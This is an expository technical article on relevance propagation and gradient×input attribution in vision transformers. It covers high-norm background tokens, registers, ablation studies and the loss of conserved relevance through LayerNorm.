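# Conservative relevance propagation through attention and normalization in vision transformers

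## Vision transformers, gradient×input and conserved relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It starts from one number the network has computed, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", and works backwards through the layers, dividing that number among the parts of the input so that the shares add up to it. Adapting LRP to transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, required new rules for attention and normalization.

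Large vision transformers are an awkward case for those rules because a few patches of plain background acquire internal vectors about ten times longer than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that these patches make up around 2% of the sequence and argued that the network reuses them for internal computation. LRP and gradient×input, a simpler method that multiplies each input value by a derivative, may give different figures for how much such a patch contributed to the score for "dog". If LRP's figure is lower, further analysis is needed to tell whether the new rules have removed an error from the gradient-based score or given a low score to a patch on which the output still depends.

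### From image to class score

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a token, a vector of $D$ numbers called channels ($D$ is 768 in the Base model and 1280 in the Huge one). The network adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark its place in the sequence, and puts an extra class token at the front. The class token starts as a learned vector with no image content.

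The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in Base and 32 in Huge, and each block has two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. LayerNorm (LN) normalizes only the copy that enters attention or the MLP, so the norm of the residual stream can grow very large.

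Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned linear maps produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each normalized token. The network compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into positive weights with a softmax, and averages the values with those weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

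where $d$ is the length of the key. Several such heads run in parallel. A token can therefore affect the others by two routes. Its value is what it delivers. Its key decides how much weight it draws, and since the weights for each query sum to one, whatever it draws the other tokens lose. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each token separately and moves nothing between them.

LayerNorm comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, who compute the mean and variance within a single case instead of over a batch of cases. In a vision transformer the case is one token, and the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ run over its $D$ channels:

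$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_c = \gamma_c\, \frac{x_c - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_c ,$$

with a learned gain $\gamma$, a learned bias $\beta$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Multiply the whole token by ten and, apart from $\epsilon$, the output stays the same. Ba and colleagues prove this invariance. The length of a high-norm token thus disappears at the entrance to every attention layer and MLP, although it remains in the residual stream.

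After the last block, the network normalizes the class token once more, and a linear layer turns it into one number per class, the logit. The logit of the class under study is the function $f$ that the methods below explain.

### Gradient×input

Gradient×input gives input $x_i$ the score

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

For a whole token, add the scores of its channels, which amounts to the dot product of the token's vector with its gradient.

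For a linear function $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, so the gradient×input score is $w_i x_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers $f$ by the same amount. The score therefore equals the leave-one-out effect, the change in output when the function is rerun without an input, provided that removing an input means setting it to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show which investment would earn more from an additional dollar. Gradient×input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, the amounts the two investments contribute to the \$115,000 total.

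Outside the linear case, gradient×input can differ greatly from the leave-one-out effect. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ is flat at $x = 10$, so gradient×input is 0, yet removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ancona and colleagues write the leave-one-out effect as the input times the *average* derivative between zero and the input's current value, whereas gradient×input uses only the derivative at the current value. Gradient×input sometimes does well, though. In one of their tests, on a small network for handwritten digits, it came closer to the effect of removing single pixels than the other gradient-based methods did.

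### Relevance and the ε-rule

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a constraint. Every unit in every layer receives a relevance, a share of the output, and the total must stay the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(0)} .$$

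This is the conservation equation. Many propagation rules satisfy it, at least approximately. The basic one for a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ is the ε-rule, which shares out the relevance of each output unit in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

Suppose an output unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and bias 1. The contributions are 6, −1 and 1, so $z = 6$. If the unit holds relevance 12 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the inputs receive 12 and −2, which sum to 10. The bias absorbs the other 2 because it contributes 1 of the 6 in $z$.

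The stabilizer $\varepsilon$, which is unrelated to the constant in LayerNorm, keeps relevance from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ is close to zero. It also absorbs some of the relevance. With an unrealistically large $\varepsilon = 6$ in the same example, the inputs receive 6 and −1, the bias 1 and the stabilizer 6.

Whether a bias breaks conservation depends partly on how its relevance is counted. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, follow Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as an extra unit with a constant activation of one, and regard its share as preserved. The relevance of the actual inputs still sums to less or more than the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the token relevances sum to the logit only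 if all the model's biases are set to zero, and recommend doing this to check the code.

LRP and gradient×input are closer relatives than their definitions suggest. In a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule and gradient×input give identical scores (for negligible $\varepsilon$). Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, went on to write gradient×input itself as a propagation rule from a layer's outputs $y_j$ to its inputs $x_i$:

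$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{R_j}{y_j}\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that output $y_j$ already holds.

In this form, one can test conservation component by component. Ali and colleagues found that it breaks at attention heads and at LayerNorm. Their remedy, CP-LRP, treats the LayerNorm scale and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, while Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the attention weights. LRP and gradient×input also differ in the MLP, because vision transformers use GELU, a smooth nonlinearity, instead of ReLU. The standard LRP rule passes relevance through GELU unchanged, while gradient×input rescales it according to the local slope. According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP code for transformers had no rule for this step.

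### Conserved, faithful, plausible

Conserving relevance is easy. A method that assigns the entire logit to the top-left patch and zero to all the others, for every image, produces scores that sum exactly to the logit but carry no information about what the network did. Such a method can even conserve relevance layer by layer, by passing all of it to the same token each time.

Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a decomposition satisfying their conservation equation is neither unique nor certain to be meaningful. In their counterexample, a linear score of 5 is the sum of two contributions, 6 and −1. Dividing the score in proportion to their absolute sizes gives shares of about 4.3 and 0.7. These shares satisfy conservation, but the input that lowered the score receives positive relevance, as if it had raised it.

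People usually want an explanation to be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and concede that the field has no agreed formal definition. In practice, researchers test explanations against interventions instead. They remove or change something, run the network again, and check whether the output changes as the scores imply.

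Conservation can conflict with agreement with interventions. Let $f = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. Removing either input takes the output from 6 to 0, so each leave-one-out effect is 6. Gradient×input also assigns 6 to each input, which matches both interventions but violates conservation because the scores sum to 12. A conservative method has only 6 to distribute, so it must understate the effect of at least one input. Attention contains this kind of product, since it multiplies weights by values. Redundancy produces the opposite mismatch. If $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, yet a conservative method must distribute a total of 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, including gradient×input and ε-LRP, the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.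 Ali and colleagues' finding that gradient×input breaks conservation inside a transformer is therefore a reason to suspect its scores, but the evidence that they are wrong has to come from their perturbation experiments.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a harsher result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that for a sum of single-feature functions each feature's score depends only on its own function. For moderately rich classes of models, using such scores to infer how a model responds to changes in a feature is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. A score of zero, for example, does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it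 does not establish how a method does on a particular trained network. The methods it names are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compare the input with a baseline, whereas LRP does not. Still, after this result we can't presume that scores are trustworthy because they add up. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs instead.

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who could tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues give an example with a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which a human would find a sensible clue, and simple occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the pixels that occlusion ranked highest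 changed the output more at first, and Integrated Gradients overtook it only after about 20 deletions. Looking at the two heatmaps would not have revealed this. High-norm tokens raise the same problem, because a heatmap that leaves the background dark and highlights the dog looks right to anyone who can see the dog, whether or not the network used the background token.

### Pixels and middle layers

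Because LRP assigns relevance in every layer, "the relevance of a patch" is ambiguous. It can mean the relevance of the patch's pixels or the relevance of the token at that position in, say, layer 20, summed over the token's channels. The relevances in each layer sum to the same logit.

By layer 20, attention has mixed so much information into a token that it no longer simply describes its own patch. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens retain less information about their own pixels than ordinary tokens do, and more about the image as a whole. For example, a background token that has gathered information from the patches showing a dog might hold 4 of a total relevance of 10 at layer 20. Propagation toward the input may then send those 4 units through attention to the dog patches, leaving no relevance at the background position in the pixel heatmap. A low pixel score is therefore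 not evidence that the model made no use of the token at layer 20. The two maps are compatible, but they require different tests. Covering the background pixels tests the pixel heatmap, while changing the token's vector at layer 20 tests the map for that layer.

A small amount of relevance is also lost at the input, because each token entering the first block is the sum of a patch's projected pixels and a position embedding, and the class token has no pixels. The pixel scores alone therefore need not sum to the full logit, even in a model without biases. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the embedding vectors, including the position embeddings, as the input.

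### Patching

Activation patching is the standard intervention on a middle layer. It replaces an internal activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another input, reruns the rest of the network, and measures the change in the output, $f(a') - f(a)$.

Attribution patching estimates, to first order, how much $f$ changes when activation $a$ is replaced with $a'$. The estimate is the gradient times the difference between the activations, $\nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$. One backward pass gives the estimates for all components, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

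When $a'$ is the zero vector, the estimate becomes $-a \cdot \nabla_a f$, which is gradient×input with the sign reversed. Findings about the errors of attribution patching therefore apply to gradient×input at a token, though most of them so far come from language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error mainly to curvature in the layers downstream of the patch. The leading term of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so for a given curvature it grows with the square of the distance between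 the two activations.

Removing a high-norm token is a bad case in both respects. The path is about ten times as long as usual, and it ends at a vector with no variance across its channels, the only place where Zhang and Wang's assumption that normalization layers are smooth fails.

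## High-norm patch tokens and what they do in the network

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens while investigating why DINOv2 did badly with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects by comparing a model's patch tokens. Its predecessor, DINO, did well with LOST, even though DINOv2 is better at most tasks. Both are vision transformers that learn from images without labels. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots on empty background, and the tokens at those spots had unusually large norms.

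### Norms, positions and probes

Darcet and colleagues measured the norm of every patch token at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, the largest version, which has 40 layers. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a few were far higher, so the researchers set a cutoff of 150 by hand. In their sample, 2.37% of tokens exceeded it, which would be about six of the 256 tokens in a 224×224 image with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches. This cutoff is specific to the model, and Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, use 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller network trained to match images with captions.

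In DINOv2 ViT-g, the high-norm tokens start to stand out around layer 15 and appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found them in Large, Huge and giant but not in Tiny, Small or Base. Size alone doesn't explain them, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (trained on labelled images) have them even in their Base versions, while the original DINO has none. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which part of the training produces them.

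High-norm tokens appear on patches that add little information to their surroundings. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours after the patch embedding and before any attention. They found that the patches that later become high-norm closely resemble their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall would. High-norm tokens are also more common near the border of the image, where photographs tend to show background.

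To find out what the tokens contain, they trained linear probes. A probe is a simple linear model that tries to read some fact off a token's vector while the network itself stays frozen. The results for DINOv2 ViT-g were as follows:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The token's own position (average distance from the truth) | 0.79 | 5.09 |
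| The patch's own pixels (L2 error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A probe on a single background token can thus identify the aircraft in 79% of images, not far below the 87.3% for the class token. This shows that the token contains the information, but not that later layers use it, and Darcet and colleagues' interpretation faces difficulties on that point.

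"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that the network uses high-norm patch tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. Its remedy was to train new models with a few register tokens, which carry no image content and which the network discards at the output. The patch outliers vanished and the registers took on the high norms. In DINOv2 ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the share of VOC 2007 images in which the object-discovery method LOST located an object correctly rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. In OpenCLIP, the LOST figure fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. These comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they can't isolate what the high-norm tokens were doing in the original ones.

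### How they form

To find where the norms grow in a trained network, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP. The largest norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6. Since an MLP does not mix tokens, whether a token gets a high norm there depends on its own vector entering the MLP.

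Very few neurons produce the high norms. Each neuron in an MLP computes one activation from the token and adds a fixed vector (its output weights) to the token, scaled by that activation. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the patch token with the largest norm. Jiang and colleagues plotted activation maps for some of these neurons, and the maps matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens. They call such neurons register neurons. The ones they examined in layer 5 have output weights concentrated in the same few channels, such as 408 and 579, which explains how so few neurons can give a token such a large norm.

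Right after the norms rise sharply, attention sinks form, and the largest share of attention that the class token gives to any one patch rises sharply too. The same sequence occurs in DINOv2 ViT-L at layer 17 of 24 and involves fewer than 25 neurons. Jiang and colleagues looked only at neurons, so attention layers or position embeddings may also help determine which tokens develop high norms.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier described a similar pattern in individual entries of a token's vector, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one example from the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries qualified, and the largest was about 2,600 against a median of 0.2. In the Large versions of CLIP (the model that OpenCLIP reproduces)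 and DINOv2, they found fewer than four unusually large entries per image, always in the same channels but on patches that varied between images. The magnitudes are smaller in vision models, below 500 according to Jiang and colleagues. On this account, a high-norm token gets its large norm from a few very large entries.

In language models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one MLP outputs massive activations when the value of a single channel in its input is large enough or, in some models, small enough (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to the combined effect of one layer's normalization and MLP parameters. Vision transformers may differ, since the positions of their massive activations change with the image, whereas in many language models the first token always has them.

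### Moving them onto an added token

Because so few neurons write the high norms, Jiang and colleagues could redirect them without retraining anything. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of images and mark the tokens whose norm exceeds the cutoff. Average each neuron's activation over those positions, in the layers up to a chosen depth, and keep the neurons with the highest averages (10 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 45 for DINOv2 ViT-L).
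2. Add one extra token to the input, a vector of zeros.
3. During the forward pass, find the largest activation of each chosen neuron across all tokens. Write that value at the extra token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.
4. Let the rest of the network run as usual.

The extra token gains a high norm and draws the attention that background patches used to draw, leaving no outliers among the patches. The register neurons' large activations can also be moved to an ordinary patch, or to a set of patches in the shape of a heart. The same intervention fails with randomly chosen neurons, even when the researchers give them the large activations of the register neurons. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which the register neurons write as well as on the size of their activations.

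CLIP models can classify images without further training by comparing them with a text for each class name, and this zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stays at 71.3% for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and at 76.4% for ViT-L/14. The attention maps lose their background spots. When Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's attention map into an object mask, its overlap with the annotated object (mean IoU) rose from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2, but the share of correct pixels in OpenCLIP fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

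On dense tasks, which need a prediction for every part of the image, DINOv2 improves about as much as it does with trained registers. Its segmentation score on the ADE20k benchmark rises from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and its depth error falls from 0.387 to 0.378. LOST's success rate on VOC 2007 rises from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% with trained registers.

OpenCLIP's score on the LOST test barely changes (30.8% to 30.9%), and Darcet and colleagues had already noticed a likely reason. The outliers appear as background spots in maps computed from OpenCLIP's keys and queries, but not in maps computed from its values. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, so the linear map that produces values sends them to roughly zero. If that's right, a high-norm token in OpenCLIP attracts attention through its key but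 adds little to the attention output through its value. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of maps, and they left the matter to future work.

The intervention changes where the large activations occur but keeps their size, the weights and the image the same. Accuracy stays steady, so classification does not depend on which token has a high norm, though it may still depend on some token having one.

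CLIP often misidentifies an object when the name of a different object is written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches containing the writing, this attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when the pixels were blanked out (7.6%). A patch that becomes a high-norm token evidently loses most of the information it contributed about its own pixels, which fits the poor scores on the position and pixel probes.

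### Setting them to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model needs its massive activations by overwriting them. In LLaMA2-7B, they set four of them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five language tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict text. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but they don't have to vary with the input. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, which are fixed terms, stored in a token.

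They repeated the test in CLIP ViT-L, overwriting the two largest activations at layer 13, and got the same pattern. In models trained with registers, they replaced the whole vector of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed the neurons instead. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 they set the register neurons to zero at every token and added no new token, and accuracy dropped by almost 16 points. They then gave each attention head one fixed key $k'$ and one fixed value $v'$, an addition that Sun and colleagues had proposed for training and call an explicit attention bias. With it the output of attention at token $i$ becomes

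$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}} .$$

For $k'$ and $v'$ they used the added token's key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. This fully restored accuracy, even though no token in any layer still had a high norm.

| Intervention | Model | What changes | What stays | ImageNet accuracy |
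|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the activations to an added token (Jiang and colleagues) | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Their position | Their size in this image | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| Set register neurons to zero (Jiang and colleagues) | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | The high norms and the sink disappear | All weights and other neurons' parameters | 71.3% → 55.6% |
| Zero them and add a fixed key and value (Jiang and colleagues) | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | No high norms, nothing specific to the image | The average effect on attention | 71.3% → 71.3% |
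| Set the two largest activations to zero (Sun and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L | Two entries | The tokens' other entries at that layer | Large drop |
| Set the same two to their average (Sun and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L | Variation of two entries between images | Their typical size, and the other entries | Negligible drop |
| Set all registers to their average in every layer (Sun and colleagues) | DINOv2 ViT-g with registers | Everything in the registers that depends on the image | The registers' average vectors | 87.0% → 87.0% |

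Part of the damage from zeroing the enormous entries in CLIP ViT-L may come from the ordinary entries that remain rather than from the loss of the enormous ones. In a token ten times the usual length, LayerNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to about a tenth of their usual size before they enter attention. Zeroing the enormous entries returns the rest to full strength, so later layers receive contents that normally hardly reach them. This objection applies less to Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because a fixed key and value repaired the damage while the formerly long tokens kept their new, ordinary length.

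The averaging results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network retrieves global information from these tokens, at least for ImageNet classification. In CLIP ViT-L, Sun and colleagues fixed only two entries, so the information could be in the others. That explanation cannot apply to the register experiment, which replaced entire vectors. However, that experiment used trained registers instead of patches, and its task requires less detail than identifying aircraft. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on DINOv2's class token and average patch, with and without the registers as extra input. Adding the registers did not help consistently (82.12% with them and 82.28% without in the Small model). The registers may well contain the image's class, but the class token also contains it.

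In *Outliers by Design*, Mihovch tried a cruder ablation on a ViT-B/16. He zeroed every input to the MLP's nonlinearity that lay more than three standard deviations from its channel's mean, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 42.4%. The ablation removes outlying values on any token, so it is weak evidence about high-norm tokens in particular.

None of these experiments deletes a high-norm token from the sequence and runs the remaining layers without it. Zeroing the register neurons has a similar effect, but the patch stays in the sequence as an ordinary token and still takes part in attention.

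### Larger models and other architectures

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, compares ways of preventing high-norm patches at a larger scale, using models with about 7 billion parameters trained for 150,000 iterations each. Without any countermeasure, the patches appeared in the sky and other plain areas, as before. Adding four registers removed them. An explicit attention bias, with a learned $k'$ and $v'$, reduced them but left some. Value gating, which adds a learned constant vector to the attention output without an extra key, removed the clear outliers but made patch norms larger in general.

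This is nearly the reverse of what Sun and colleagues saw when they trained small GPT-2 language models, where the extra key and value eliminated massive activations but a constant vector alone did not. The bias account may still be right for both, but which kind of bias works as a substitute seems to depend on the model.

The 7B runs also cast doubt on the benefit of removing the outliers. Without a countermeasure, the model scored 86.4% on ImageNet and 53.2 on ADE20k segmentation; with registers, it scored 86.6% and 53.0. Differences this small may be noise, but the gain in segmentation that Darcet and colleagues reported did not appear. During the long training of the final model, which has registers, patch norms stayed stable, but segmentation got worse after roughly 200,000 iterations as the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token. The model also developed a few channels with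 very large values at every patch. Removing those channels from the trained model made little difference, so large values are not always important.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated Darcet and colleagues' analysis on more models, and much of it held up. In DINOv2 ViT-g, a probe identified the correct ImageNet class from a high-norm token in 68.3% of cases, against 50.0% for an ordinary patch token. The accuracy gap also appeared in OpenCLIP-B (69.5% against 59.2%) and the medium-sized DeiT-III (79.0% against 69.2%). In all three models, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing their own patch's pixels. The link between model size and high-norm tokens was weaker than the original paper suggested, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many of these tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

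Baxevanakis and colleagues found a different pattern in Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions. In PVT, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification (63.5% against 69.3%), but their positions could be predicted from them perfectly, as would happen if they always formed in the same place. The study counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some, even if they do not form a separate group. Still, conclusions about standard vision transformers cannot be assumed to hold for these designs without new tests.

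Baxevanakis and colleagues also dispute that bright spots in attention maps are always high-norm tokens, because in DINOv2 ViT-L they saw strong spots in the attention map without matching norms at the output. A simpler explanation may be that they measured the norms of tokens leaving the last layer, whereas the last attention map depends on the tokens entering it, which may still have high norms. Jiang and colleagues found that patch norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they identified outliers one layer earlier. Sun and colleagues likewise report that the model's massive activations are absent from the final output.

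### Is the high norm the root cause?

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a more general effect they call lazy aggregation. Training only on labels for whole images doesn't require a network to keep information about an object in that object's patches, and attention lets the network spread that information over the more numerous background patches.

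They compare each patch token with the class token at the output and count how often the most similar patch falls inside the annotated box around the object. This happens in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, a convolutional network without attention, and in 42.7% for a vision transformer trained on labels. Adding registers to the transformer removes the high norms, but the rate is still 41.5%. In OpenCLIP, registers lower the rate from 39.8% to 37.6%. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reaches only 45.3%.

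The bias also appears early. In a ViT-B/16 the score stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 throughout training, while in DINOv2 the high norms appear only after a third of training. Shi and colleagues then changed the class token so that, for each channel, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. In the model trained on labels, this raised the score from 42.7% to 55.1% and removed the high norms.

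These results are good evidence that background patches can resemble the class token without having high norms, and that registers don't eliminate this resemblance. They are weaker evidence that lazy aggregation causes the high norms, since the new method changes the whole course of training and could remove them for other reasons. The resemblance also doesn't show that the class token took information from a patch, because both may have received the same information.

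Shi and colleagues report one intervention on the input. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, they masked the patches most similar to the class token and reran the network. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half the patches masked, and at best it rose by 1.2 points. Masking the least similar patches instead lowered it by up to 60 points. The pixels of the most similar patches, which are mostly background, are evidently dispensable. But the patches were chosen by similarity, not by norm, and the network processes the masked image from the first layer. It can therefore form new high-norm tokens elsewhere, or perhaps on the masked areas themselves, which are as uniform as sky. Accuracy can thus survive the loss of a patch's pixels even if the network depends on the high-norm token that forms there.

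### What the interventions establish

The causal evidence is strongest for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Its zero-shot accuracy depends on having a sink somewhere, but not on the sink's position, its high norm as such, or any information it holds about the particular image. The more limited results for CLIP ViT-L are consistent with this. Most of the descriptive findings come from DINOv2, but there is less causal evidence for it. Moving its high norms leaves classification unchanged and improves dense tasks, and fixing the registers in its register-trained versions does no harm. None of the experiments above measures how zeroing the outliers on DINOv2's own patches affects accuracy.

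How much a high-norm token matters to the output depends on what an attribution method compares it with. Replacing the token with a zero vector can change the output a great deal, but replacing it with the average of such tokens across images hardly affects classification. Gradient×input estimates the effect of replacing the token with zero, so a large score would not be wrong merely because the token holds nothing specific to the image.

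The experiments also don't show whether the effect comes through the token's key or its value. Zeroing the register neurons removes both from the sink, and the attention bias restores both. Some of the 16 points may come from the constant vector that the sink adds, and some from the attention that the other patches receive once the sink is gone. Outliers leave only faint traces in OpenCLIP's values, which suggests the latter, but none of these studies tested this by restoring the key without the value. A rule that propagates relevance only through values could not capture an effect that comes through the key.

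Finally, the losses above are measured in accuracy over whole test sets, while relevance propagation divides up one logit for one image. Removing a token can shift that logit considerably without changing the predicted class.

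## LayerNorm: the exact gradient and the rule that holds the scale constant

Attention and the MLP take only normalized tokens as input, so any method that works backwards from the logit must pass through at least one LayerNorm to reach a high-norm patch. Gradient×input loses almost all of its relevance at the LayerNorm, for both ordinary and high-norm tokens.

### Why the scores sum to almost zero

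Without its learned gain and bias, LayerNorm acts on a token $x$ with $D$ channels in two steps. It subtracts the mean to get $\tilde x_c = x_c - \mu$, then divides by the scale $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ to get the output $y_c = \tilde x_c / s$. Ali and colleagues analyse the centering and the division separately.

Centering conserves relevance because multiplying $x$ by any factor multiplies $\tilde x$ by the same factor. For any function with this property, the inputs times their derivatives add up to the output: $\sum_i x_i\, \partial \tilde x_c/\partial x_i = \tilde x_c$.

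The division causes the loss. Since $s$ depends on every channel, the derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{\delta_{ci}}{s} - \frac{\tilde x_c\, \tilde x_i}{D s^3},$$

where $\delta_{ci}$ is 1 if $c = i$ and 0 otherwise. The first term describes the change in the numerator. The second describes the change in the scale: pushing a channel further from the mean makes $s$ larger, which shrinks every output. Multiply by $\tilde x_i$, sum over $i$, and use $\sum_i \tilde x_i^2 = D\sigma^2$:

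$$\sum_i \tilde x_i \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \tilde x_i} = y_c - y_c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} = y_c\,\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \sigma^2}.$$

The same fraction applies to every output channel, so it applies to the total:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \sigma^2} \sum_c R(y_c).$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, one millionth of the relevance survives.

The reason is scale invariance. For any function $F$, the sum of gradient×input over a token's channels equals the rate at which $F$ changes as the token gets longer:

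$$x \cdot \nabla F(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt} F(t x)\right|_{t=1}.$$

Lengthening a token without changing its direction leaves the LayerNorm output unchanged (apart from $\epsilon$), so the output's rate of change in that direction is zero and the channel scores must sum to zero. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the token, but it need not be small, and individual channels can have large scores.

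A token with ten times the norm has a hundred times the variance, so the surviving fraction falls from one millionth to one hundred-millionth. Both are practically zero, so a single LayerNorm gives no reason to expect gradient×input to treat high-norm tokens differently from others.

Ali and colleagues describe taking the mean and variance over the activations of one channel, and their matrix for subtracting the mean has a row for each token in the sequence. A vision transformer instead averages over the channels of one token. The algebra is the same in both cases, but averaging over tokens would let LayerNorm move relevance from one patch to another, whereas averaging over channels keeps it at the patch where it arrived.

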